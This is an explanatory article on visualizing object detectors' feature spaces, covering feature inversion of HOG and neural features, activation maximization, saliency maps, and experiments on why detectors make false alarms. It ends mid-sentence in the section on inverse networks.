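# Visualizing the feature space of object detectors

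## Object detectors, their features and three ways to look inside

An object detector is a program that lists the objects in an image, giving each a class label such as "car" and a rectangular box marking its location. Driverless vehicles and medical imaging both use detectors. Modern detectors are neural networks, which compute large arrays of intermediate numbers, called features, between the input pixels and the output boxes. A detector's feature space is the space of all vectors that these numbers can form. Feature-space visualization turns these vectors, or scores that the network computes from them, into pictures that people can inspect. The motive is mostly practical. Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, hope that knowing which visual cues a detector relies on will help researchers diagnose its errors and improve it.

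### From a street photograph to labelled boxes

A street photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high might show a parked car, a woman walking past it and a bicycle against a lamp post. A computer stores it as an array of 921,600 numbers, three colour values for each pixel.

The first part of the detector, the backbone, slides small learned filters over the image in layer after layer. Each filter produces a channel, a coarse map of how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. The backbone in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) typically shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction and outputs 2,048 channels. It turns the street photograph into 614,400 numbers, called features, arranged in a grid of 20 by 15 positions with a vector of 2,048 numbers at each.

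Next come candidate boxes. Many detectors start from anchors, which are boxes of preset position and size. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, centre nine anchors (three sizes in three shapes) on every position of a feature grid that typically has about 2,400 positions, which makes some 21,600 candidates for one image. Nearly all of them will lie on road, wall or sky. A classification head computes scores for what each candidate contains, and a regression head computes a correction to its box. With $x_a$ and $w_a$ for the centre and width of the anchor, and $x$ and $w$ for those of the corrected box, the horizontal corrections are

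$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a}, \qquad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a},$$

and the vertical ones have the same form. Suppose an anchor 128 pixels square sits over the left part of the car, with its centre at $x = 200$. If the head outputs $t_x = 0.25$ and $t_w = 0.405$, and zero for the two vertical corrections, the centre moves 32 pixels to the right and the width grows to 192 pixels, and the box now fits the whole car.

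Neighbouring anchors often land on the same car, so the raw output contains several nearly identical car boxes. Detectors measure their overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a second car box is the same size as the first, 192 by 128 pixels, but lies 48 pixels further right. The two share a strip 144 pixels wide and together cover a strip 240 pixels wide. The heights cancel, so the IoU is 144/240, or 0.6. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit (say 0.5), and repeats this with the best remaining box. This deletes the second car box, and removing low-scoring boxes then leaves three detections: a car, a person and a bicycle.

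The usual score for a detector's accuracy is average precision (AP), which also depends on IoU. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a real object of that class passes a threshold. A second detection of the same object counts as an error. An evaluator ranks all detections on a test set by confidence and, at each step down the list, records the share of detections so far that are correct (precision) and the share of real objects found so far (recall). AP is precision averaged over the whole range of recall. On COCO, the collection of everyday photographs that most researchers use to compare detectors, evaluators also average AP over the classes and over a series of IoU thresholds, up to a very strict 0.95.

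### Four designs

The oldest relevant design applies a linear classifier to a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) describe how to compute HOG in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. At each pixel, the program calculates differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which give the direction and strength of any edge. It sorts these gradients into 18 directions, adds them up within small cells, and rescales the sums over blocks of two by two cells. The detector then slides a window over the picture, multiplies each HOG value in the window by a fixed weight, and adds up the products to get a score. The deformable parts model (DPM), the best-known refinement, matches HOG templates of an object and of its parts.

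Faster R-CNN has two stages. A region proposal network first scores every anchor only as object or background and adjusts its box. A second network then classifies about 300 surviving proposals and corrects their boxes again. In training, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a real box is above 0.7, or if no other anchor fits that box better. It counts as background if its IoU is below 0.3 with every real box. The square anchor in the example has an IoU of 0.67 with the car, so it would count as an object only if no other anchor fit the car better. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), training both stages together improves the proposals enough that the detector needs fewer of them.

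Single-stage detectors such as RetinaNet and the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") skip the proposal step. One convolutional network classifies and corrects all candidates in a single pass over the image. The usual versions still need NMS at the end.

The Detection Transformer (DETR), introduced by Carion and colleagues, uses neither anchors nor NMS. Its transformer encoder mixes information between all positions in the backbone's grid of features. A decoder then fills a fixed number of slots, each of which starts from a learned vector called an object query. Each slot outputs either a class and a box or the label "no object". DETR uses 100 slots for COCO, according to the survey *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). That is enough for every training image, since they contain 7 objects on average and 63 at most. For the street photograph, three slots would ideally report objects and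 the other 97 would output "no object". Duplicates are rare because training pairs each real object with exactly one slot and penalizes any other slot that reports the same object instead of "no object". Carion and colleagues found DETR about as accurate overall as a well-tuned Faster R-CNN, clearly better on large objects and worse on small ones.

### Why nobody can read the features directly

One grid position of the street photograph has 2,048 dimensions, and a person can plot only three. The channels have no names, and a channel doesn't always stand for one nameable thing. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a unit of the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies. There are also many units to examine, since the same network has more than 5,000 channels in nine layers, according to the textbook chapter *Learned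 Features*.

The deeper obstacle is that many images share one feature vector. Two neighbouring pixels on the wall behind the car might have brightness 10 and 20. HOG starts from their difference, which is 10. In stronger light their values might be 110 and 120, but the difference would still be 10. Every later step of HOG uses only such differences, so the dim wall and the bright wall produce the same features, and no method can tell from those features which wall the camera recorded. Later steps discard more information. If all the gradients in a block double, the rescaling cancels the change. Combining a cell's gradients into one histogram discards their exact positions within the cell. Convolutional networks also lose information through max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so (3, 7, 1, 2) and (7, 0, 0, 6) both become 7.

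Engineers want some of this loss, because a detector should recognize a car even in the shade. But the loss limits what we can conclude from a picture made from features. Mahendran and Vedaldi produced five visibly different images from the 1,000 numbers that a classifier computes for one photograph just before its final probabilities. The five images were practically equivalent to the network. A reconstruction is therefore one of many possible images, and the features alone do not determine which one appears.

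### Three questions and their formulas

Researchers look inside a detector to answer different questions, but the resulting images can all look like pictures of "what the detector sees". The names also overlap. Olah and colleagues note that some of the literature used "feature visualization" for what most people now call saliency maps.

*What does this feature vector retain of the image?* Feature inversion answers this. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the features of an image $x$, and $\Phi_0 = \Phi(x_0)$ for those of the street photograph $x_0$. Feature inversion looks for

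$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x).$$

The first term measures how far the features of the candidate image are from the target. The second term, $R$, penalizes unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step along the gradient, so any detail specific to the street must come from $\Phi_0$. If repeated runs recover the same outline of the car but different colours, the features hold the outline and have probably lost the colour. A single run is much weaker evidence, because a missing detail may only mean that the search stopped too early.

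*Which image drives this unit, or this score, highest?* Here the street photograph drops out altogether. Activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009, looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - R(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the value of one unit, of a whole channel, or of an output such as the "car" score of one anchor. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) survey the method in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The basic procedure repeats one update,

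$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_t},$$

with small step sizes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. It resembles the training of a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. One pitfall is that the result need not be specific to its target. An image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, and it may then fail to show what sets the hartebeest unit apart.

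Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, write inversion and activation maximization as the same optimization problem with different loss functions. The loss is a distance to the target features for inversion and the negative of a weighted sum of features for activation maximization.

*Which pixels drove this detection?* Attribution keeps the photograph fixed and gives every pixel a value for its influence on one score $S$, say the "car" score of the winning box. The result is a saliency map. In its simplest form the value at row $i$ and column $j$ is

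$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|_{x = x_0},$$

where $k$ runs over the three colours. A large value means that a slight change to that pixel would shift the score a good deal. That is sensitivity, and it need not equal the pixel's share in the result. Another form of attribution covers a region $r$ with a grey patch and records the drop in the score, $M_r = S(x_0) - S(x_0 \text{ with } r \text{ covered})$. Either way the map describes one prediction on one image. It can show that the score depends on the region around the front wheel, and leave open whether the roundness, the texture or the road beneath was the cue.

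### Image priors, and why a search without one ends in noise

The penalty $R$ in the first two formulas is an image prior, which is any constraint or learned model that pushes a synthesized picture towards looking natural. Without one, activation maximization usually fails to explain anything. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates a classifier's "bell pepper" output but looks to a human like fine-grained noise.

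Part of the reason is that many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose, for simplicity, that a score were a weighted sum of the 921,600 values in the street photograph, with weights of plus or minus 0.001. Shifting each value by one brightness level in the favourable direction would raise the score by about 922, and a person would not see the difference. Real networks are more complicated, but the search can still raise the score by accumulating tiny changes, and the objective does not reward a coherent car over scattered specks. The network has also been trained only on natural images, so its behaviour on anything else is more or less arbitrary. Olah and colleagues add that layers that shrink the grid create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which build up in the image. They also say that they do not fully understand the effect.

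Priors range from mild to very strong. Mahendran and Vedaldi combine a limit on pixel intensity with a penalty on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels,

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ their reconstructions had isolated spikes; $\beta = 2$ removed the spikes but blurred the edges. They also shift the image by a few random pixels at each step (jitter), which favours patterns that survive a small displacement and gives crisper structures. These methods act only locally, so an image for "bell pepper" may still consist of several scattered pieces of pepper. It is then hard to tell whether the network never learned the whole vegetable or pieces were just easier for the search to produce. A stronger prior is to search only among the outputs of a second network trained to generate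 realistic images. The pictures look far better, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the prior. This ambiguity affects every synthesized image to some degree, and it gets worse as the pictures get more convincing.

### From classifiers to detectors

Two papers from the end of 2013 set the pattern for this work, both on networks that give a whole image one label. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) took a channel's nine strongest activations over a set of real images and projected each one back through the network to the pixels. The second layer responded to corners and colour edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dog faces, and the fifth to entire objects in varying poses. The top images for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little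 in common, but the projections showed that it responded to the grass behind the objects. They also introduced the grey-patch test and used it to check the projections. When they covered the part of the photograph that a projection showed, the channel's activity fell sharply.

A month later, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented both class images and gradient saliency maps. The class images came from activation maximization with a simple penalty on large pixel values. Both techniques use the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, but only the saliency maps describe a particular photograph. These maps contained information about an object's position, although the network had never trained on boxes. Simonyan and colleagues grew the salient pixels into regions of similar colour and drew boxes around them. The resulting boxes had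 an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, against 29.9% for the winner.

Visualization methods for detectors came later than those for classifiers, largely because of the form of a detector's output. A classifier with 1,000 classes always returns 1,000 scores, and "make the car score high" refers to one of them. A detector returns three labelled boxes for the street photograph and perhaps eleven for the next one. Visualizing "the car detection" therefore requires choosing one candidate out of thousands, and then either its class score or the position of its box. Visualizing a whole scene is harder still, because the detector has to classify every candidate outside the chosen objects as background.

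NMS adds a mathematical obstacle because a slight change to the pixels usually does not affect whether a box is deleted, and occasionally reverses that decision. Gradient methods therefore have no slope to follow from the final list of boxes back to the image. Cao and Johnson give this as a reason why the standard tools for classifiers do not carry over to detectors. DETR avoids NMS but still returns a set, so the experimenter has to choose among its 100 slots. Attribution also requires choosing a target, and researchers eventually developed saliency methods for detectors. Feature inversion is the least affected because its target is a vector that the detector computes before it produces any boxes. Researchers could therefore invert the HOG features of early detectors without using the output.

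## Reconstructing images from the features of early detectors

A deformable parts model, run on a photograph from the PASCAL VOC test set, detects a car with high confidence in a patch of sea water. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) converted the patch's HOG features back into an image, and the result looks like a car. They argued that such errors come from the features, so a better learning algorithm or more training data would probably not remove them. Researchers at the time disagreed about whether a detector's failures came from its features, its training data or its learning algorithm, and each cause called for different work.

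Other researchers had already inverted several hand-designed features. In 2001 Oliva and Torralba used a simple iterative procedure to recover an image from its gist descriptor, a short summary of the layout of a whole scene. Weinzaepfel and colleagues (2011) rebuilt photographs from SIFT, which records edge directions around selected points, by finding similar patches in a huge database and blending them. D'Angelo and colleagues (2012) started from binary descriptors, which reduce a patch to a string of bits, and solved for the image analytically without a database. Each of these methods suited one kind of feature, but Vondrick and colleagues treated inversion as a learning problem, so their method, HOGgles, could learn to invert any feature. As far as they knew, they were the first to invert HOG.

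Mahendran and Vedaldi explain that the DPM version of HOG stores 31 numbers for each cell, 27 for edge directions and 4 for texture. A cell 8 pixels square contains 64 grey pixels. Researchers usually displayed the numbers as a glyph, a black-and-white diagram with a small star of strokes in each cell and brighter strokes for stronger edges. The glyph is hard to read and gives little idea of how HOG's rescaling changes a scene. Vondrick and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a man in a dark room. The background looks black to a person, but HOG amplifies its faint gradients, and the inverted image contains a wall, a lamp post and a chair. The same amplification could turn faint ripples on water into edges as strong as those of a car body.

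### Paired dictionaries

The obvious way to invert HOG is to search for an image whose features match the target. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, tried this with numerically estimated gradients. The results were poor, probably because HOG is very sensitive to noise and the search often gets stuck in local minima. Their main method avoids searching through pixels.

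It uses a dictionary, meaning a list of small building blocks. Each entry is a pair, with a patch of image on one side and a patch of HOG features on the other. One entry might pair a horizontal edge with the HOG values that go with such an edge. The image halves form the columns of a matrix $U$ and the feature halves form the columns of a matrix $V$. The method assumes that one set of coefficients $\alpha$ describes both an image patch $x$ and its features $\phi$:

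$$x \approx U\alpha, \qquad \phi \approx V\alpha.$$

To learn the dictionary, the program takes about a million patches $x_i$ from photographs, computes their features $\phi_i$, and solves

$$\min_{U,V,\alpha} \sum_i \lVert x_i - U\alpha_i \rVert^2 + \lVert \phi_i - V\alpha_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha_i \rVert_1,$$

with a limit on the size of the entries in $U$ and $V$. The first two terms ask the same coefficients to rebuild both the patch and its features. The last term adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, so each patch uses only a few entries. The finished dictionary has about 1,000 pairs. Learning it takes a few hours, and only has to happen once for each type of feature.

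Inverting a new feature vector $\phi$ then takes two steps. The program finds sparse coefficients that fit the features,

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \lVert V\alpha - \phi \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_1,$$

and it outputs the picture $U\alpha^*$. Suppose the fit gives 0.8 to the pair with the horizontal edge, 0.3 to a pair with an arc, and zero to everything else. The output is 0.8 times the edge patch plus 0.3 times the arc patch. The fit is a convex problem with no false minima, so a desktop computer finishes in a couple of seconds. Replacing the sparse penalty with one on squared coefficients also works, but it tends to blur the image.

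Dictionary learning becomes too computationally demanding for large templates, so the dictionary covers only blocks of 5 by 5 cells. To invert a larger template, the program inverts every 5 by 5 block in it and averages the resulting pictures where they overlap. The pictures are reasonable for templates of 10 by 10 cells or more but blurred for a single 5 by 5 block.

The method relies on the coefficients carrying over from one half of the dictionary to the other, and it doesn't check whether the output image has the HOG features it started from. Vondrick and colleagues later tested this by computing HOG on an inverted image and inverting the result again, and they found a small loss, mostly of fine detail. The output is always a blend of patches from natural photographs, so even features that came from no photograph will produce photograph-like edges and shading.

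### Several images for one feature

Since many images share one HOG vector, a single inversion can mislead. The 2015 version of the method therefore looks for a set of images that all match the features but differ from one another:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_N} \; \sum_{i} \lVert f(x_i) - \phi \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{j<i} \left( x_i^T A x_j \right)^2 .$$

Here $f$ computes the features, and the second sum penalizes pairs of images that resemble each other. The matrix $A$ defines how resemblance is measured. The identity matrix compares images pixel by pixel, while other choices compare only edges, only average colours, or only one region of the image. A larger $\gamma$ makes the images more varied but match the features less closely. In practice the program represents each image by its dictionary coefficients and finds the images greedily, fixing each one before computing the next.

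Vondrick and colleagues inverted the HOG features of a photograph of a man three times. His head and a vertical edge in the background moved slightly from one picture to the next. These shifts show how far an edge can move while its HOG features stay nearly the same. The method also worked on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. The pictures were blurred but kept rough shapes and colours, and the variants differed in hue. Simpler ways of getting variety did worse. Adding noise to the feature vector gave nearly identical pictures, and banning the dictionary entries that earlier pictures had used gave pictures that no longer matched the features.

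If a detail changes between versions, the features probably don't determine it. A detail that all the versions share is harder to interpret, because they all use the same dictionary and could share the detail for that reason alone.

### People and pixels rank the methods differently

Vondrick and colleagues compared paired dictionaries with three simpler ways of inverting HOG.

*Exemplar LDA* (linear discriminant analysis) trains a detector on a single positive example, the features to be inverted. Its weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\phi - \mu)$, where $\phi$ is the feature vector to be inverted, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of features in a large dataset. The method runs this detector over a database of photographs and averages the windows that score highest. These windows usually contain the wrong kind of object, but they have edges in similar places, so their average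 resembles the original. The method is slow because every inversion requires searching the whole database.

*Ridge regression* treats grey images and their features as jointly Gaussian and returns the most probable image for the given features,

$$f^{-1}(\phi) = \Sigma_{X\Phi}\,\Sigma_{\Phi\Phi}^{-1}(\phi - \mu_\Phi) + \mu_X,$$

where $\mu_X$ and $\mu_\Phi$ are the average image and average feature vector, $\Sigma_{X\Phi}$ records how pixels vary with features, and $\Sigma_{\Phi\Phi}$ records how features vary with one another. One matrix multiplication does the job in under a second. The pictures come out blurred, because the most probable image under this model is an average over all the shifted images with the same features.

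*Direct optimization* searches for a combination of edge-like patterns whose HOG features match the target. It adjusts the weight of one pattern at a time and restarts from several random points. Its images have more fine detail and more noise.

The researchers scored each method by the correlation between its picture and the original photograph. They also ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, using 2,000 windows around objects in PASCAL photographs. Three people who had passed a training course and an exam viewed each window and chose one of 20 classes, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. Some participants saw glyphs instead of reconstructions, as did a group of PhD students in computer vision at MIT.

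| Method | Correlation with original pixels | Objects that people named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Paired dictionaries | 0.637 | 38.3% |
| Direct optimization | 0.620 | 35.5% |
| Exemplar LDA | 0.671 | 28.2% |
| Ridge regression | 0.656 | 25.8% |
| HOG glyph, read by PhD students | – | 23.3% |
| HOG glyph, read by online workers | – | 19.1% |

Of the four reconstruction methods, exemplar LDA and ridge regression had the highest pixel correlations with the original images but were the worst at helping people recognize objects. This can happen when the features don't record exactly where something is. Suppose one of the first four pixels in a row of eight is bright, and the features don't record which. A method that picks one of the four positions at random draws a sharp dot, whose correlation with the original is 1 if the position is right and about −0.14 if it is wrong, for an average of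 0.14. A method that spreads the brightness evenly over the four positions scores 0.38 every time. Pixel correlation therefore rewards blur when the features don't determine a position, but people need edges to recognize an object, so pixel error alone is a poor basis for choosing an inversion method for human viewers.

Recognition rates also varied widely between classes. With paired dictionaries, people recognized 68.2% of television sets and 67.6% of persons, but only 9.1% of potted plants. Direct optimization did better than paired dictionaries on 9 of the 20 classes, including cats (38.1% against 19.9%), so the overall lead of 2.8 points for paired dictionaries is a weak reason to prefer them. Their lead over the glyph is much more convincing, although the glyph did better on bicycles (40.5% against 30.7%), probably because wheels leave a distinctive circle of gradients. The PhD students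 did not recognize any sheep or sofas from glyphs.

A HOG-based detector tended to score well on the classes that people found easy to recognize in these pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.77. So a person can roughly predict which classes such a detector will do well on by looking at inverted features. This fits the idea that HOG limits both people and detectors, though some classes may be harder than others in any representation.

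### Optimizing the pixels after all

Mahendran and Vedaldi returned to searching for the pixels directly and made it work. They rewrote HOG as a small convolutional network. For each of $K = 18$ directions $u_k$, a fixed filter computes how much of the brightness gradient $g$ at a pixel points that way. An activation function then assigns the whole gradient to the closest direction:

$$h_k = \begin{cases} \lVert g \rVert & \text{if } \langle g, u_k \rangle > \lVert g \rVert \cos(\pi/K), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

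With 18 directions, the condition holds when the gradient lies within 10 degrees of $u_k$. Further layers carry out the remaining steps of HOG and cap every number at 0.2. The network's outputs are numerically indistinguishable from those of the standard HOG software, and backpropagation can compute how each pixel affects each feature. Vondrick and colleagues had only estimated these effects numerically. The search uses their total-variation penalty as its image prior. *See the Difference* (2015) also inverts HOG by differentiating it, but uses the original variant, which ignores whether an edge runs from dark to light or from light to dark. Its pictures are therefore not strictly comparable with those of HOGgles.

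In the extended version of their paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the HOG features of 100 ImageNet photographs with HOGgles and with their own method, then computed HOG again on the results. They measured error as the squared distance from the target features divided by the squared length of the target. The error was 60.1% for HOGgles and 36.6% for their method, but HOGgles took only 2 or 3 seconds per image and their method took about 60. The comparison was likely to favour their method, which minimizes this distance, while HOGgles never computes it. The distance is still the right measure of how faithful a picture is to the features. A HOGgles picture can be easy to recognize even though its features are far from the target.

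Their experiments also indicate which steps of HOG lose the most information. Sharing each gradient between neighbouring directions, instead of assigning it to one, cut the error from 36.6% to 11.6%. A dense version of SIFT gave an error of 9.4% and noticeably more detailed pictures, which they attributed to its milder rescaling. Much of HOG's information loss therefore comes from particular design choices, and hand-designed features without those losses already existed.

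The two groups also made pictures of what a DPM has learned, using the weights in its HOG templates. Vondrick and colleagues set the negative weights to zero and inverted the rest as if they were HOG features. People can often name the class, such as bus or bottle, from the results. Mahendran and Vedaldi object that a template is not a HOG vector. It contains negative numbers, which HOG never produces, and even after these are removed, there is usually no image with exactly those features. They instead applied activation maximization to the detector's score, which takes the negative weights into account. In a car detector, a negative weight marks an edge that lowers the score, and HOGgles leaves such edges out. The pictures made with activation maximization show finer detail in the bicycle wheel and the top of the bottle. The HOGgles pictures have stronger and straighter edges, for example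 along the roof of the car, which Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect come from the dictionary.

### Can the dictionary put a car in the water?

That suspicion also applies to the sea-water picture. Vondrick and colleagues inverted the highest-scoring false alarms of a DPM for persons, chairs and cars, and every resulting picture looked like a correct detection. The original photographs included a bus that the detector had classified as a chair and cherries that it had classified as a person. They wrote in 2012 that "the features are to blame". In the 2015 version they are a little more careful, noting that detectors make many different types of error.

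The dictionary probably adds information that is missing from the features. HOG contains no colour, but when Vondrick and colleagues trained a dictionary on colour images, it often coloured grass and sky correctly. The colour came from the training photographs, in which grassy texture is usually green. Man-made objects got arbitrary colours. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), which replaces the dictionary with a trained network, also reports correct colours for grass and trees. Such methods could also turn a few horizontal edges into a car's bonnet and windscreen, which would be hard to notice as an addition in a grey picture.

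Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, tested what happens when the features contain no object. They drew 150,000 random vectors and inverted them with HOGgles. Unlike random pixels, which look like static, the inverted HOG features had some of the structure of an image. Online workers searched these pictures for a given object, such as a car. The average of the pictures they picked as cars looked like a vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky. The viewers' expectations clearly influenced their choices. In a version with neural-network features, workers looking for sports balls picked red ones in India and brown or orange ones in the United States. The researchers suggest that cricket, American football and basketball explain the difference.

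But the workers' choices were consistent enough to produce a detector that beat chance. Vondrick and colleagues subtracted the average feature vector of the rejected pictures from that of the accepted ones and used the result as a detector template on real photographs. For televisions, the HOG template reached an average precision of 27.0%, against 2.6% for chance. The inverted pictures must therefore have conveyed real information about the vectors they were made from.

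The examples also call for some caution because they were the highest-scoring false alarms. A high score means that the features match the car template, so some resemblance to a car was expected. The pictures do make it less likely that the detector had learned a senseless template that responds to things no person would associate with a car. The errors look reasonable in HOG space, but they may still be avoidable. Inverting low-scoring patches of water with the same dictionary would be a useful control. If those inversions also looked like cars, the sea-water picture would mean very little.

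### Would a better classifier have removed the false alarms?

Even if the picture is accurate, it shows only that the sea water and a car look alike to people after inversion. This is not enough to support the claim about learning algorithms, because a classifier works on the feature vectors, and two vectors can give similar pictures while differing in ways that a classifier could use. Vondrick and colleagues found evidence that their pictures leave things out. They ran a slow program that drew triangles at random and kept only those that improved the match to the HOG features. After a few days, its picture contained fine detail that the paired dictionary had missed. That detail was in the features and available to any classifier, but a person looking at the HOGgles picture would not have seen it.

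In the extreme case, a real car and a patch of water would have identical features, and no classifier could tell them apart. Tatu and colleagues showed in 2011 that noise can make any two images nearly identical in SIFT space. But Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such noise has a special structure that is very unlikely in natural photographs. A photograph of sea water would have to match one of a car without this added noise.

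Vondrick and colleagues tested this by using people as the classifier. They took about 5,000 of a DPM's top detections for each of several PASCAL classes and inverted the HOG features of every window. About 20% of the detections were correct. Online workers then said whether each resulting picture contained the object. Each window's score was the share of 25 people who said yes, and the researchers compared the ranking by these scores with the DPM's own.

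Human participants tied with the DPM on cars and did slightly better on chairs, while cats showed the most room for improvement over the DPM. Participants did slightly worse than the DPM on the person category, which the researchers attributed to humans readily seeing people in abstract drawings. Other participants judged the original photographs of the chair windows almost perfectly. The researchers reasoned that humans are the ideal learner and still had trouble, so the DPM was probably very close to the limit of what HOG allows.

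The near-perfect result on photographs shows that a lot of information is lost between the photograph and the inverted picture, but not how much of it is lost in HOG and how much in the inversion. Calling the workers ideal learners is also too generous. The pictures depended on HOG features alone, so a person ranking them is in effect a classifier on HOG features, trained by a lifetime of seeing objects such as cats. People beat the DPM on chairs and cats, so a better classifier on the same features must exist for those categories, which counts against the claim that better learning won't help. There may still be a better classifier for the categories where people only tied, because the workers had little experience reading these pictures, which had already lost detail.

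The experiment partly answers the worry about the dictionary. Four windows in five were false alarms. If the dictionary had produced a convincing car in all of them, people could not have ranked the car windows as well as the DPM did. Vondrick and colleagues mention a limit of the set-up in a footnote. The experiment used only windows that the DPM had already reported, so the curves compare people with the DPM but don't give the accuracy of either on a full test. This selection probably put the DPM at a disadvantage, since it removed the many windows that the DPM rejects easily.

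The claim that more data won't help can be tested more directly, without pictures. In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) collected about ten times the usual number of PASCAL training examples for 11 classes and trained HOG detectors on them. Detectors made of rigid templates soon stopped improving much, at about 10 templates with 100 examples each. Accuracy was still rising slowly on a logarithmic scale, but at that rate the motorbike detector would have needed $10^{12}$ examples to reach an average precision of 95%. So far, these results agree with the claim.

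Changing the model helped a good deal. For faces, rigid templates levelled off at 76% average precision with 900 training examples. A part-based model on HOG features reached 91% with fewer than 200, although it needed people to mark landmarks such as the eyes and mouth on the training faces. Without those marks, part-based models reached about 79%. For buses, sharing parts between templates raised average precision from 56% to 64%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the early ceiling was not a limitation of the feature space. Some ceiling must exist, since even the best possible classifier makes errors when different objects have the same features, but nobody can compute it for HOG. Each better model on the same features raises the lower bound on that ceiling.

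This result doesn't refute the claim about the sea water, because the detector that detected a car there was already a part-based model. For such models, the evidence on adding training data mostly supports Vondrick and colleagues. In *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015), the average precision of a deformable part model (DPM) for cars and horses rose modestly with more training images and then levelled off. A detector built from many classifiers, each trained on a single example, kept improving up to the largest training set but remained less accurate than the DPM. The decisive experiment would be to train a stronger classifier on HOG features and check whether the patch of water still scores as high as real cars.

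Detection research soon moved to richer features, as Vondrick and colleagues had recommended. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, which computes the features of about 2,000 candidate regions with a convolutional network and classifies them with linear classifiers much like those used on HOG. On PASCAL VOC 2010, its average precision over the 20 classes was 53.7%, against 33.4% for DPM. Precision rose from 49.7% to 60.0% for cars, from 17.2% to 27.9% for chairs, and from 27.0% to 69.9% for cats. Of the overall gain, 3.5 points came from a step that corrects the boxes, not from the features. The region proposals can't explain much of the gain, because an earlier system with the same kind of proposals and SIFT-based features had reached only 35.1%.

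So better features removed many errors, which strongly supports the advice but lends weaker support to the diagnosis. Girshick and colleagues got their features by training a network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, and then tuning it on PASCAL. The tuning alone added 8 points. Their better features therefore came from a better learning algorithm and a bigger dataset. The original claim makes sense only for learning on top of fixed HOG features. In that setting, it looks about right for training a DPM on more data, but too pessimistic about better models.

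## Reconstructing images from the layers of a detection transformer

A dictionary of small patches suits HOG because each HOG value depends on only a few neighbouring cells. HOGgles gave blurred pictures for AlexNet, where a value in a late layer can depend on most of the photograph. DETR's features are harder still to invert because the decoder's output no longer forms a grid. Researchers therefore replaced the dictionary with a neural network trained to reconstruct the image from the detector's features.

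### Training an inverse network

Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox introduced this approach in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*. They kept AlexNet's weights fixed and trained a separate inverse network for each of its layers. The inverse network for the final layer takes AlexNet's 1,000 class scores, turns them into a grid of 4 by 4 positions, and doubles the width and height of the grid five times to reach an image of 128 by 128 pixels. With $g_w$ for the inverse network and $w$ for its weights, training solves

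$$\min_w \sum_i \lVert x_i - g_w(\Phi(x_i)) \rVert^2,$$

where the $x_i$ are photographs from ImageNet and $\Phi(x_i)$ are their features.

This loss compares pixels instead of the features that Mahendran and Vedaldi's search compares. The inverse network needs no hand-written image prior because it learns from the training photographs what images usually look like. It also needs no gradient of the features, so it works on hand-designed features that have none. Training takes up to 60 passes through the dataset, but inverting a new feature vector then takes about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 6 seconds for the search.

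### Squared error returns an average

Suppose a feature vector fits a photograph of a red bus nine times in ten and the same photograph with a blue bus once. Write colours as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, so that the red bus is (1, 0, 0) and the blue one is (0, 0, 1). The inverse network sees the same features either way and must return one colour, $(r, 0, b)$. Its expected squared error is

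$$0.9\left[(1-r)^2 + b^2\right] + 0.1\left[r^2 + (1-b)^2\right].$$

This error is smallest at $r = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, where it equals 0.18. Pure red would have an error of 0.20 and pure blue 1.80. The best answer is therefore a slightly purplish red that none of the buses has. If the evidence were evenly split, the best answer would be purple.

The same calculation applies to every pixel. A network that minimizes squared error approximates the average of all natural images that could have produced the features, weighted by how common they are:

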